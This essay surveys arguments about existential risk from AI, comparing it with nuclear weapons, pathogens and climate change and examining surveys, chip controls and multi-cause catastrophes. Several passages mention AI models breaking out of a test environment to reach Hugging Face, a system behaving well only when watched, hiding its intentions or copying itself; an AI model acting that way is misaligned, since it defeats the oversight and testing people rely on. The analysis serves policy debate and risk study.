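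The press shortened the survey's wording much as it later shortened the statements of September 2026. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 results were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and nobody knows how the researchers who answered it divided their 5% between extinction and disempowerment.

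Nolan noted that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median in the 2022 survey, but the survey question had no time limit and included disempowerment, whereas Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. The 2023 question with a 100-year limit gives a better comparison. If the 5% risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.5% per decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's figure. People who expect a superintelligence soon wouldn't spread the risk evenly, and the researchers answered three years before Hubinger did, but the gap is much too large for the two figures to count as agreement.

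More recent surveys are hard to compare with this one. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the first question to the audience of an event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, and the adapted question was about "unimpeded" AI development, so the result is weak evidence of what other people think.

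In July 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published 272 experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030. On the current path, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the chances of the leading harms stayed above 10% even with some countermeasures. These figures are higher than most of the older ones and cover a much shorter period, but they are estimates of catastrophic harm, not extinction.

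In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. The models also chose the most likely cause from the four groups of Hendrycks and colleagues. Loss of control received 88% of the answers, an AI race 10%, and malicious use almost none. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher probabilities. Kauk doesn't treat the answers as independent judgements, because they probably reflect published surveys and other human writing in the training data. The answers are better evidence of what people usually write about AI x-risk, which is mostly about loss of control.

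### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for serious discussion of actual risks, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Critics who share this view worry about harms such as biased decisions, false information and lost jobs, which AI can cause without being superintelligent.

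*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into several claims about cause and effect. One is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success could have caused both the investment and the worry, and hype doesn't have to reduce concern about present harms. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives use the subject to push for self-regulation, though it finds that companies' public statements also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

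Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then compared how much the groups worried about each kind of risk.

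Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes a person worry less about another.

It is weaker evidence about politics. A participant can express more concern about everything without giving anything up, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted but leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented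 social and environmental harms less visible. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation.

People who want the public to act on existential risk may do better to talk about more familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives.

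The trade-off between working on present harms and future ones also depends on how a catastrophe would happen. It is greatest for a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, because work on biased hiring software, for example, would do little to prevent one. If Kasirzadeh or Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are right, some present harms are early steps towards an existential catastrophe, and a government that reduced manipulation or secured its power grid would be working on both problems at once.

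## The objection that one label hides different mechanisms

An asteroid impact, an engineered virus and a permanent dictatorship can all be existential risks, but nobody could prevent all three in the same way. Some critics think a label that covers such different dangers encourages bad reasoning. Set out in full, their objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers define existential risk by its outcome, not by its causes.
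2. Different existential risks lead to that outcome by different routes.
3. The remedies for a danger depend on its route.
4. Therefore, people who reason from one existential risk to another are likely to go wrong.

The first premise is true of the definitions Bostrom, Ord and Greaves use. The conclusion is too broad, because two dangers with the same worst outcome are alike in how much humanity could lose. If AI and nuclear war were equally likely to end humanity, that would be a good reason to take them equally seriously. The premises cast doubt only on inferences about causes and remedies, such as the idea that an agency inspecting uranium plants is a good model for one inspecting data centres.

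Critics usually make only part of this argument. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the source of harm, exposure is what it can reach, and vulnerability is how easily the exposed things suffer damage. In warnings about extinction, the exposure is clear enough, since it could include every human life from some date onwards. But the hazard is just "AI", a term Benthall thinks is too imprecise for such a serious claim, and it is hard to know what to make safer without a more specific hazard.

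### The statement of 2023

The best-known comparison between AI and other global dangers is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published in May 2023. The signatories, who included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as it should for pandemics, nuclear war and other "societal-scale risks".

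This sentence compares priorities without describing causes. It calls pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale" risks, but not possible causes of extinction. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a stronger comparison: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Readers could easily take that to mean the two dangers were equally probable, which the signatories had not claimed.

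The sentence was deliberately short. According to its preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". People with different fears could all sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told a reporter that there were "numerous pathways" to such risks, including AI-designed bioweapons, according to Bova's *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*. A month later he and two colleagues published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which proposes separate ways to reduce each of its four kinds of risk. Hendrycks evidently accepted the second and third premises, at least within AI, and still thought the statement was useful.

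He also said in the press release that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed "the same level of effort". He cited Covid-19 as an example of a danger the public had ignored until it arrived. These lessons are about effort and timing, so they don't depend on AI working like a bomb or a virus. Two signatories, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, have each gone further and pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI.

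The science writer Philip Ball objects to talking about AI as if it were a disease. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complains that Amodei described AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, "like a virus". Nobody makes a natural virus, but OpenAI chose how to test the models that broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that the company had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the models a route to the internet. Someone who sees the incident as an outbreak will look for ways to contain the next one, and may forget to ask whether the company was negligent. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the real counter-argument to the industry's warnings is about "the framing", not the probabilities.

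Ball's objection applies more to natural pandemics than to engineered ones. If a laboratory released a virus it had made, people would want to know who was responsible.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. Mueller's *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares the fear of AI to earlier predictions of doom, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 warning that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident prophecies, but they are much weaker evidence about AI itself, because whatever prevented a nuclear war, such as the fear of retaliation, might not restrain a machine. Mueller himself calls AI a rather odd subject for this kind of alarm.

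### Four dangers compared

The table tests the second and third premises on four dangers. For AI, it covers only loss of control.

| | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | AI loss of control | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts? | A few governments, deliberately or by mistake | A state, a small group or a careless laboratory | An AI system, after people build and run it | Billions of people, none of whom want the harm |
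| Does the harm spread by itself? | The explosions don't; smoke and famine could | Yes, from person to person | It could, if the system copied itself | Partly: warming can cause more warming |
| What scarce input can people control? | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Nothing as scarce; suppliers of made-to-order DNA come closest | Advanced chips, mainly before and during training | None: fossil fuels are abundant |
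| How much warning is there? | Minutes once missiles are in flight | Days or weeks, or none if symptoms appear late | Unknown; the system might hide its intentions | Decades |
| Do partial failures teach anything? | Yes, from false alarms and the bombs of 1945 | Yes, from epidemics and laboratory leaks | Yes, unless a stronger system behaves differently | Yes, though some changes may be irreversible |
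| What are the main remedies? | Arms reduction, safer command systems, material controls | Laboratory security, DNA screening, early detection, vaccines | Alignment research, monitoring, limits on development | Lower emissions, adaptation |

The second premise is well supported. The leaders of nine states could end the nuclear danger if they agreed to disarm, but no group that small could stop climate change, because billions of people would have to heat their homes, travel and farm differently. The dangers also share some features. A pathogen and an escaped AI system could both multiply, and nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI systems both need large, expensive projects. The 2023 statement's comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war therefore fit different aspects of AI.

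Partial failures can also help people who want to cause harm. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice and accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published their work, which alerted other biologists to a hazard but also gave anyone with bad intentions an idea of how to make smallpox deadlier. A false alarm in a missile warning system is less useful to an attacker.

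Lessons from a weaker AI system may not carry over to a stronger one. Engineers can fix the security flaws that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face. But a more capable system might behave well in every test because it detects that people are watching, so the absence of failures would be misleading.

The dangers also differ in whether research can resolve the uncertainty about them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if it may turn out to be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements removed the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because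 no amount of observation now will show whether leaders will start a war in ten years. That suggests doing more research on misalignment before adopting burdensome restrictions.

Their contrast holds for the chance of a nuclear war, but less well for the chance that one would end humanity. The latter is partly speculative too, because it depends in part on how much soot would rise and how badly harvests would fail, which research could also help to settle.

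### Whether remedies follow routes

Several researchers sort AI risks by cause because they accept the third premise. *The AI Risk Spectrum* does so "to understand intervention points". Chin traces each catastrophe's causal pathway to find measures against it. But Chin also looks for attributes that several risks share, because some measures work against all risks with a given attribute.

A recent report shows how much the estimated harm can depend on the mechanism. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* compared 17 threats to global health. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *《柳叶刀》警告：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), the commission put only nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI in its top tier, for threats that could cause human extinction before 2100. It estimated that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by then, and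 nuclear conflict about 9.35 billion. These figures don't support the article's headline claim that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity, because they measure lost years of healthy life and not the probability of extinction. The commission considered that probability low for both.

The commission described only one way AI could lead to extinction, which was someone using it to design or alter a pathogen or toxin for a biological weapon. Its figure is therefore a reason to screen DNA orders, prepare for epidemics and restrict what chatbots will explain, but it is not evidence about loss of control. Quoting it in support of alignment research would be the mistake that the objection predicts.

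Even a single incident can call for different remedies, depending on what caused it. *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) compares OpenAI's hacking tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway and hoping that none of them crashes. If the problem was reckless testing, ordinary safety rules for experiments would solve most of it, but if it was an early sign that capable systems evade control, stronger containment would only delay the danger.

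Remedies for different AI dangers can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power. Making powerful models widely available would give more people the means to defend themselves but could make an uncontrollable system harder to stop. A policy against "AI x-risk" could therefore reduce one existential risk and increase another.

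The third premise is weaker for measures that limit damage after a disaster has begun. Food reserves would help after a nuclear war, a crop disease or a large volcanic eruption. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan say that screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), accordingly want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, with alignment as only one part. But a food reserve that might feed the survivors of a nuclear winter would do little against a hostile superintelligence.

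### What uranium controls can teach about AI chips

Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Governments can therefore restrict sales of the material and the equipment for making it, without having to watch everyone who understands nuclear physics. IAEA inspectors check that civilian stocks stay in civilian use. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call this system "essentially an export cartel", which works only because its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Nine states have nuclear weapons despite these controls, but as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has had one.

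AI's closest equivalent to uranium is the advanced computer chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and finds several plans for chip controls similar to those on uranium. One of them, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. Member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely, and restrict chip supplies to countries that refused to join.

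For such a plan to work as well as uranium controls have, chips would have to resemble uranium in four ways.

| Condition | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do without the input | True of every nuclear bomb | True for training the largest models, but better methods reduce the number needed |
| Few suppliers can make it | True | True of the best chips now, but Chinese companies may catch up |
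| Authorities can keep track of it | Mostly | Partly: smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of chips to China |
| Each additional weapon needs more of it | True | Untrue for training: anyone with a trained model's file can copy it |

The last condition is the most important. Every additional bomb needs more material, but an AI model can be copied without further training. Running the copies takes chips, though far fewer than training the original did. Once a developer publishes a model's file, or a thief steals it, export controls can't bring it back. Kapoor and Narayanan say that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so controls on dangerous capabilities can delay their spread by only a few months. They acknowledge that this delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to repair their software.

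Chip controls are also aimed at the wrong source of some AI dangers. Uranium controls were designed to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of warheads. Similarly, keeping chips from a hostile state would do little to stop an American company from losing control of its AI if it could buy as many chips as it liked. To reduce that danger, governments would have to limit what the leading developers could train. Such limits would be more like a treaty to cut superpower arsenals than like uranium controls.

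Horowitz and Kahn see two further differences between nuclear technology and AI. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important military use, whereas AI has thousands of ordinary uses. Even a single old bomb changes a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. A treaty about warheads, which inspectors can count, is easier to write than one about AI performance, which is a matter of degree. Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as aviation standards and drug regulation. These suit faulty products well, but it is less clear how they would deal with a system that deliberately deceived its testers. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that a superintelligence might give its creator a sudden, lasting advantage like the one nuclear weapons gave theirs.

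Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with ordinary AI products. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not unsafe power stations, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on the country that ran the plant. They expect the same of careless AI adoption. The comparison would not hold for a system that escaped and copied itself across borders, which they discuss separately as misalignment.

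Nuclear history is more useful as a source of lessons about politics. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and, according to one study Hatz reviews, saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably meet the same response, because the lesson depends on how rival governments behave, not on the technology. Hatz argues that people can also use nuclear history to find concepts, to warn against policies that won't work for AI, and to make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike.

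Soviet spies learned the secrets of the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. Ord also concludes from this nuclear history that an AI developer's ideas would leak, so a developer that put off safety research until a powerful system was nearly ready would have little time for it. This reasoning arguably applies better to AI than to bombs, because a rival that steals an idea for an AI model doesn't need uranium to use it.

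The nuclear comparison fits military AI best, because governments are again the main actors, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their criticism. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main precedent, partly because it addresses "existential-level risks" comparable to those from military AI. Comparable risks are a reason to look for a treaty, but not to expect the same terms to work. The paper admits that no historical analogy is perfect and says that adding other frameworks would fragment its argument.

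Even where a nuclear-style agreement made sense, governments might be slower to want one. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that leaders feel less urgency about information technologies because their harms are hard to see. Everyone could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but AI has produced no comparable event. People who worry about loss of control fear that humanity might not recover from the first one.

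### Ranking dangers without explaining them

Defenders of the label can accept all three premises and still reply that its purpose is to identify dangers that deserve attention because so much is at stake, not to explain their causes. A doctor can likewise decide which patients to treat first without assuming that they all have the same illness. Once the dangers are identified, specialists can study each one separately.

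The philosopher Huw Price argues for sorting risks by severity in *Big bang, low bar*. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. The principle applies equally to viruses and machines, and it puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to dismiss a danger than on those who want to investigate it.

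This reply works as a defense of the 2023 statement, which was about priority. But severity alone isn't enough to rank the risks. On Ord's figures, even an asteroid impact, at 1 in 1,000,000 over a century, would be too likely to ignore by Price's standard, so nearly everything on Bostrom's list would pass. To choose among the risks that pass, people also need to know how much difference they can make, which depends on how each catastrophe would happen. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that, other things being equal, a risk is more serious if our actions can significantly change its probability.

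### No second chance

Another reply is that existential risks have more in common than their severity. An existential catastrophe is irreversible, so people can't learn to manage it by trial and error, as Bostrom pointed out in 2002. Whatever the cause, people have to act on incomplete evidence before it happens.

This qualifies the third premise, since it identifies something every remedy must do. It also supports some shared lessons about institutions. Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses and a company that trains AI models could both learn from this to protect staff who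 report unwelcome news.

Advice to listen to the engineers is useful but general, since it leaves out what the engineers should look for. No one can learn from a final catastrophe, but people can learn a good deal from smaller failures, and more about some dangers than others. Climate scientists can check their predictions against each year's temperatures, while researchers who fear a superintelligence have to make inferences from much weaker systems.

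### Shared incentives

Daniel Schmachtenberger challenges the second premise more directly. According to Civilization Emerging, he holds that almost all catastrophic risks share the same "generator functions", or underlying causes. These include incentives that reward harmful behaviour, leaders who gain from short-term decisions about long-term problems, and win-lose competition made more dangerous by exponential technology. On this view, people can slow the dangers one at a time, at great expense, but catastrophe remains inevitable until the causes change. According to the site, groups that each study one category of risk also miss how a disaster in one can set off a disaster in another.

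The pattern appears in AI development, climate change and nuclear weapons. A company that delays an AI model to test it may lose customers to a less careful rival. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone, and a government that gives up its nuclear weapons alone may leave itself vulnerable to those that keep theirs. In each case, those who take the risk gain from it, while others bear much of the harm. If Schmachtenberger is right, the routes in the table differ mainly in their last stages.

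His account fits some dangers poorly. Competitive pressure was not why Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a biological weapon. Incentives don't determine whether an asteroid is on course for the Earth, though they may explain why governments spend little on watching for one. The same technology can also create different incentives, as Narayanan and Kapoor's contrast between nuclear weapons and nuclear power shows. Win-lose competition also leads to overfishing and unsafe factories, so it can't explain by itself why some harms threaten the whole species.

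"Inevitable" is also hard to justify. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than four-fifths from its Cold War peak, even though the great powers never stopped competing. Schmachtenberger could reply that the reduction only postponed the danger, and Ord's expectation that arsenals will grow again partly supports that reply.

The third premise largely holds even if the incentives are the same. Governments could reduce harmful competition by counting warheads, taxing carbon or inspecting AI laboratories, and an expert in one of these would still have much to learn about the others. Shared incentives are a better reason to reform international institutions in general than to copy a particular treaty.

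### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes more precisely what dangerous technologies have in common. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed), but humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent a technology.

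Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the materials. Somebody would destroy a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen, and others would soon follow. Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

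Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

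He defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so the main hypothesis is about global catastrophe, though he mentions a stricter version for existential catastrophe.

The hypothesis groups several dangers as cases of technology giving people destructive powers faster than societies learn to restrain them. Cheap tools for making pathogens could let a small group kill millions. A new weapon could favor whichever state struck first. A profitable process could cause enormous damage that nobody could regulate. An experiment could also have a hidden danger. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum summary of the paper, attributes this last case to bad luck, not a failure to cooperate.

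This weakens the second premise, but Bostrom's own proposals support the third. He suggests guarding against engineered pathogens by running background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesiser. For weapons that reward a first strike, he suggests better ways to settle international disputes. Only his most general remedy, much stronger policing and global government, would cover many kinds of black ball. It would require constant worldwide surveillance, which could make a permanent dictatorship possible. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance, according to a summary of Hanson (2018), *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

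The thought experiment also helps explain why uranium controls are a poor model for controlling other technologies. They worked partly because nuclear bombs happen to need a rare material, and Bostrom argues that the next dangerous technology may not need one.

Loss of control over AI fits the hypothesis only in part. Competition between companies or countries could lead them to build unsafe systems, as one would expect from his account of weak global governance. But the other two features concern human criminals and fanatics. Even police who could stop all of them would not prevent a catastrophe caused by a careful, law-abiding company misjudging its own system. Police could enforce a ban on such systems, but only if someone had already recognised the danger.

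## How to classify a catastrophe with several causes

Lists of existential risks have separate entries for AI, pathogens and war, but one catastrophe could involve all three. Suppose an AI system helps a small group make a contagious virus, which they release during a war between two nuclear-armed states. The fighting has destroyed hospitals and scattered medical staff, so the disease spreads much further than it would have in peacetime. Most of humanity dies. The survivors never rebuild, and eventually they die out too.

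It is hard to say whether this is an AI risk, a biological risk or a risk of the nuclear age. Without the AI, the group might never have had a virus to release. The virus caused most of the deaths, but without the war, doctors might have contained the outbreak. Existing lists don't settle the question. The Lancet commission of October 2026 counted biological weapons designed with AI as malicious use of AI. Ord's row for AI covers only "unaligned" systems, so he would presumably put the same event under engineered pandemics. His table has no row for a war fought with conventional weapons, although he thinks war between great powers adds more than a percentage point to the total risk over the next century.

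### One probability, many causes

Harth (2020), in *Existential Risk is a single category*, argues that there is no correct way to assign a catastrophe with several causes to just one of them, and no need to. Existential risk is the probability of a set of outcomes, and neither Bostrom nor anyone else defines those outcomes by their cause. In Harth's example, nuclear weapons cause a partial collapse of civilisation, and an extremist group then ends the world with an engineered virus. Whether to blame nuclear weapons or bioterrorism is "neither well-defined, nor does it matter", and Harth considers it more important how much each factor adds to the total probability.

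An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when people divide the risk by cause. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of the next century, and 55 of them end in an existential catastrophe. In each row of the table, the catastrophe needs every factor marked "yes".

| How the catastrophe happens | Centuries | AI | Pathogen | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | 30 | Yes | No | No |
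| AI-assisted pandemic in peacetime | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI-assisted pandemic in wartime | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic without AI in peacetime | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Pandemic without AI in wartime | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| War alone | 5 | No | No | Yes |

An AI researcher who estimates the existential risk "from AI" will count 41 centuries. A biologist will count 20 "from pathogens", and a historian of war will count 14. Each of them is right, but their figures add up to 75, which is 20 more than the number of centuries that end in catastrophe. The sum counts the ten centuries with two causes twice, and the five with three causes three times. To combine any two of the estimates correctly, one has to subtract the overlap:

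P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

For AI and pathogens that gives 41 + 20 − 11 = 50 centuries.

Assigning each catastrophe to a single cause avoids the double counting, but then the ranking depends on the assignment. If the 11 AI-assisted pandemics go under pathogens, AI causes 30 catastrophes and pathogens cause 20, but if they go under AI, it causes 41 and pathogens cause 9. AI looks one and a half times as dangerous as pathogens on the first list and more than four times as dangerous on the second, though both describe the same 1,000 centuries.

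Harth would ask how many catastrophes would be prevented by removing a given factor. Removing AI would prevent 41, removing pathogens 20, and removing war 14. These figures also add up to 75. This time each figure is correct, but adding them would be an error because removing any one of the three factors would save the same five centuries. A factor can also be present without making much difference. If the virus makers would have succeeded without AI in three of the 11 AI-assisted pandemics, removing AI would prevent only 38 catastrophes.

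Researchers have estimated AI's contribution to smaller epidemics in this way. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people. The median specialist gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. On those figures, AI would account for four-fifths of the risk in a world with such models. This share can be calculated without deciding whether the epidemic itself is "an AI risk".

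*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model to make a similar comparison for attacks by lone individuals. If AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. By the paper's estimate, that increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

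Such estimates can change with new evidence. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a controlled trial of whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of an outbreak would only double, which suggests that skill is just one of the things an attacker needs.

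Harth also objects to saying that climate change "is not an existential risk" but might contribute to others, because anyone choosing a policy needs to know its effect on total existential risk, however indirect. A critic commenting under the post pointed out that a climate policy could also increase the total, for example by slowing economic growth and so leaving societies less able to cope with losses. Harth replied that this supports the single category, because someone who looked only at "x-risk from climate change" would see an improvement and miss the harm. The critic also pointed out that direct effects are much easier to study than indirect ones, and that nobody can look fifty years ahead without ignoring some effects. This is harder to answer. Harth is right that indirect effects count toward the total, but in practice people can estimate only parts of it.

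*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum post, suggests that what counts as a "factor" depends on what someone is trying to change. Two people could therefore classify the same catastrophe differently. Someone who works on biological policy will treat great-power conflict as an outside factor that makes pandemics worse, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as the outside factor.

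### Whether to guard against the virus or the AI

Benthall looks for the direct hazard, the thing that does the damage. If AI helps someone make a "supervirus", that is the virus, and if a swarm of AI agents sets off nuclear weapons, it is the weapons. Benthall therefore finds it strange that warnings about extinction cause alarm about AI but not about underinvestment in epidemiology or nuclear disarmament. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for virologists, and AI safety researchers haven't answered it. If such a virus is feasible, people may still invent it without AI, but later. Benthall wants public health institutions and liability rules that discourage anyone from making one, with or without AI.

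Sotos (2021) made an earlier, more detailed version of this argument in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. Sotos separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and even words. An intelligence with no peripheral systems couldn't hurt anyone. Stalin's brain was not superintelligent, but it was connected to the Soviet security apparatus, and about a million people died in two years.

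Sotos then tries to calculate how much a superintelligence would add to the danger from humans. Suppose 3,000 molecular biologists know how to bring down civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is

ln 2 ÷ (3,000 × 0.000001) ≈ 231 years

A superintelligence with the same one-in-a-million chance would be like one more biologist, and would shorten this period by 28 days.

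The result depends heavily on the assumption that a superintelligence would be no more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to about 50,000 biologists, and argues that the world will probably have that many capable humans before it has a murderous machine. But if the superintelligence came first and were added to the original 3,000, the period would fall from 231 years to about 13. Sotos's formula supports putting the human danger first only if that danger is already large or the machine is not very dangerous.

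Benthall's advice is sound for the AI-assisted pandemic, since vaccines and working hospitals would help wherever the virus came from. It fits less well when an AI acts for itself. If people blocked its plan to use a virus, a capable system could try something else, so there would be no single hazard to guard against. Benthall partly concedes this by treating the fear of domination by AI as a different kind of risk. Hinton had expressed that fear when he told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall suggests studying what a dominating AI would depend on, including energy, components and whoever pays its running costs.

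Dangerous tools would still be worth guarding. Sotos points out that a machine might devise a perfect plan within minutes but still have to wait for billions of doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which would give people a chance to stop it. But gradual disempowerment involves no weapon, so guarding against viruses and bombs would do nothing to prevent it.

Benthall's point about timing also omits the number of people who could make the virus, which AI might increase from a hundred to a hundred thousand. Even if AI only brought forward the date at which somebody could make it, delaying that date could save lives if governments used the time to prepare.

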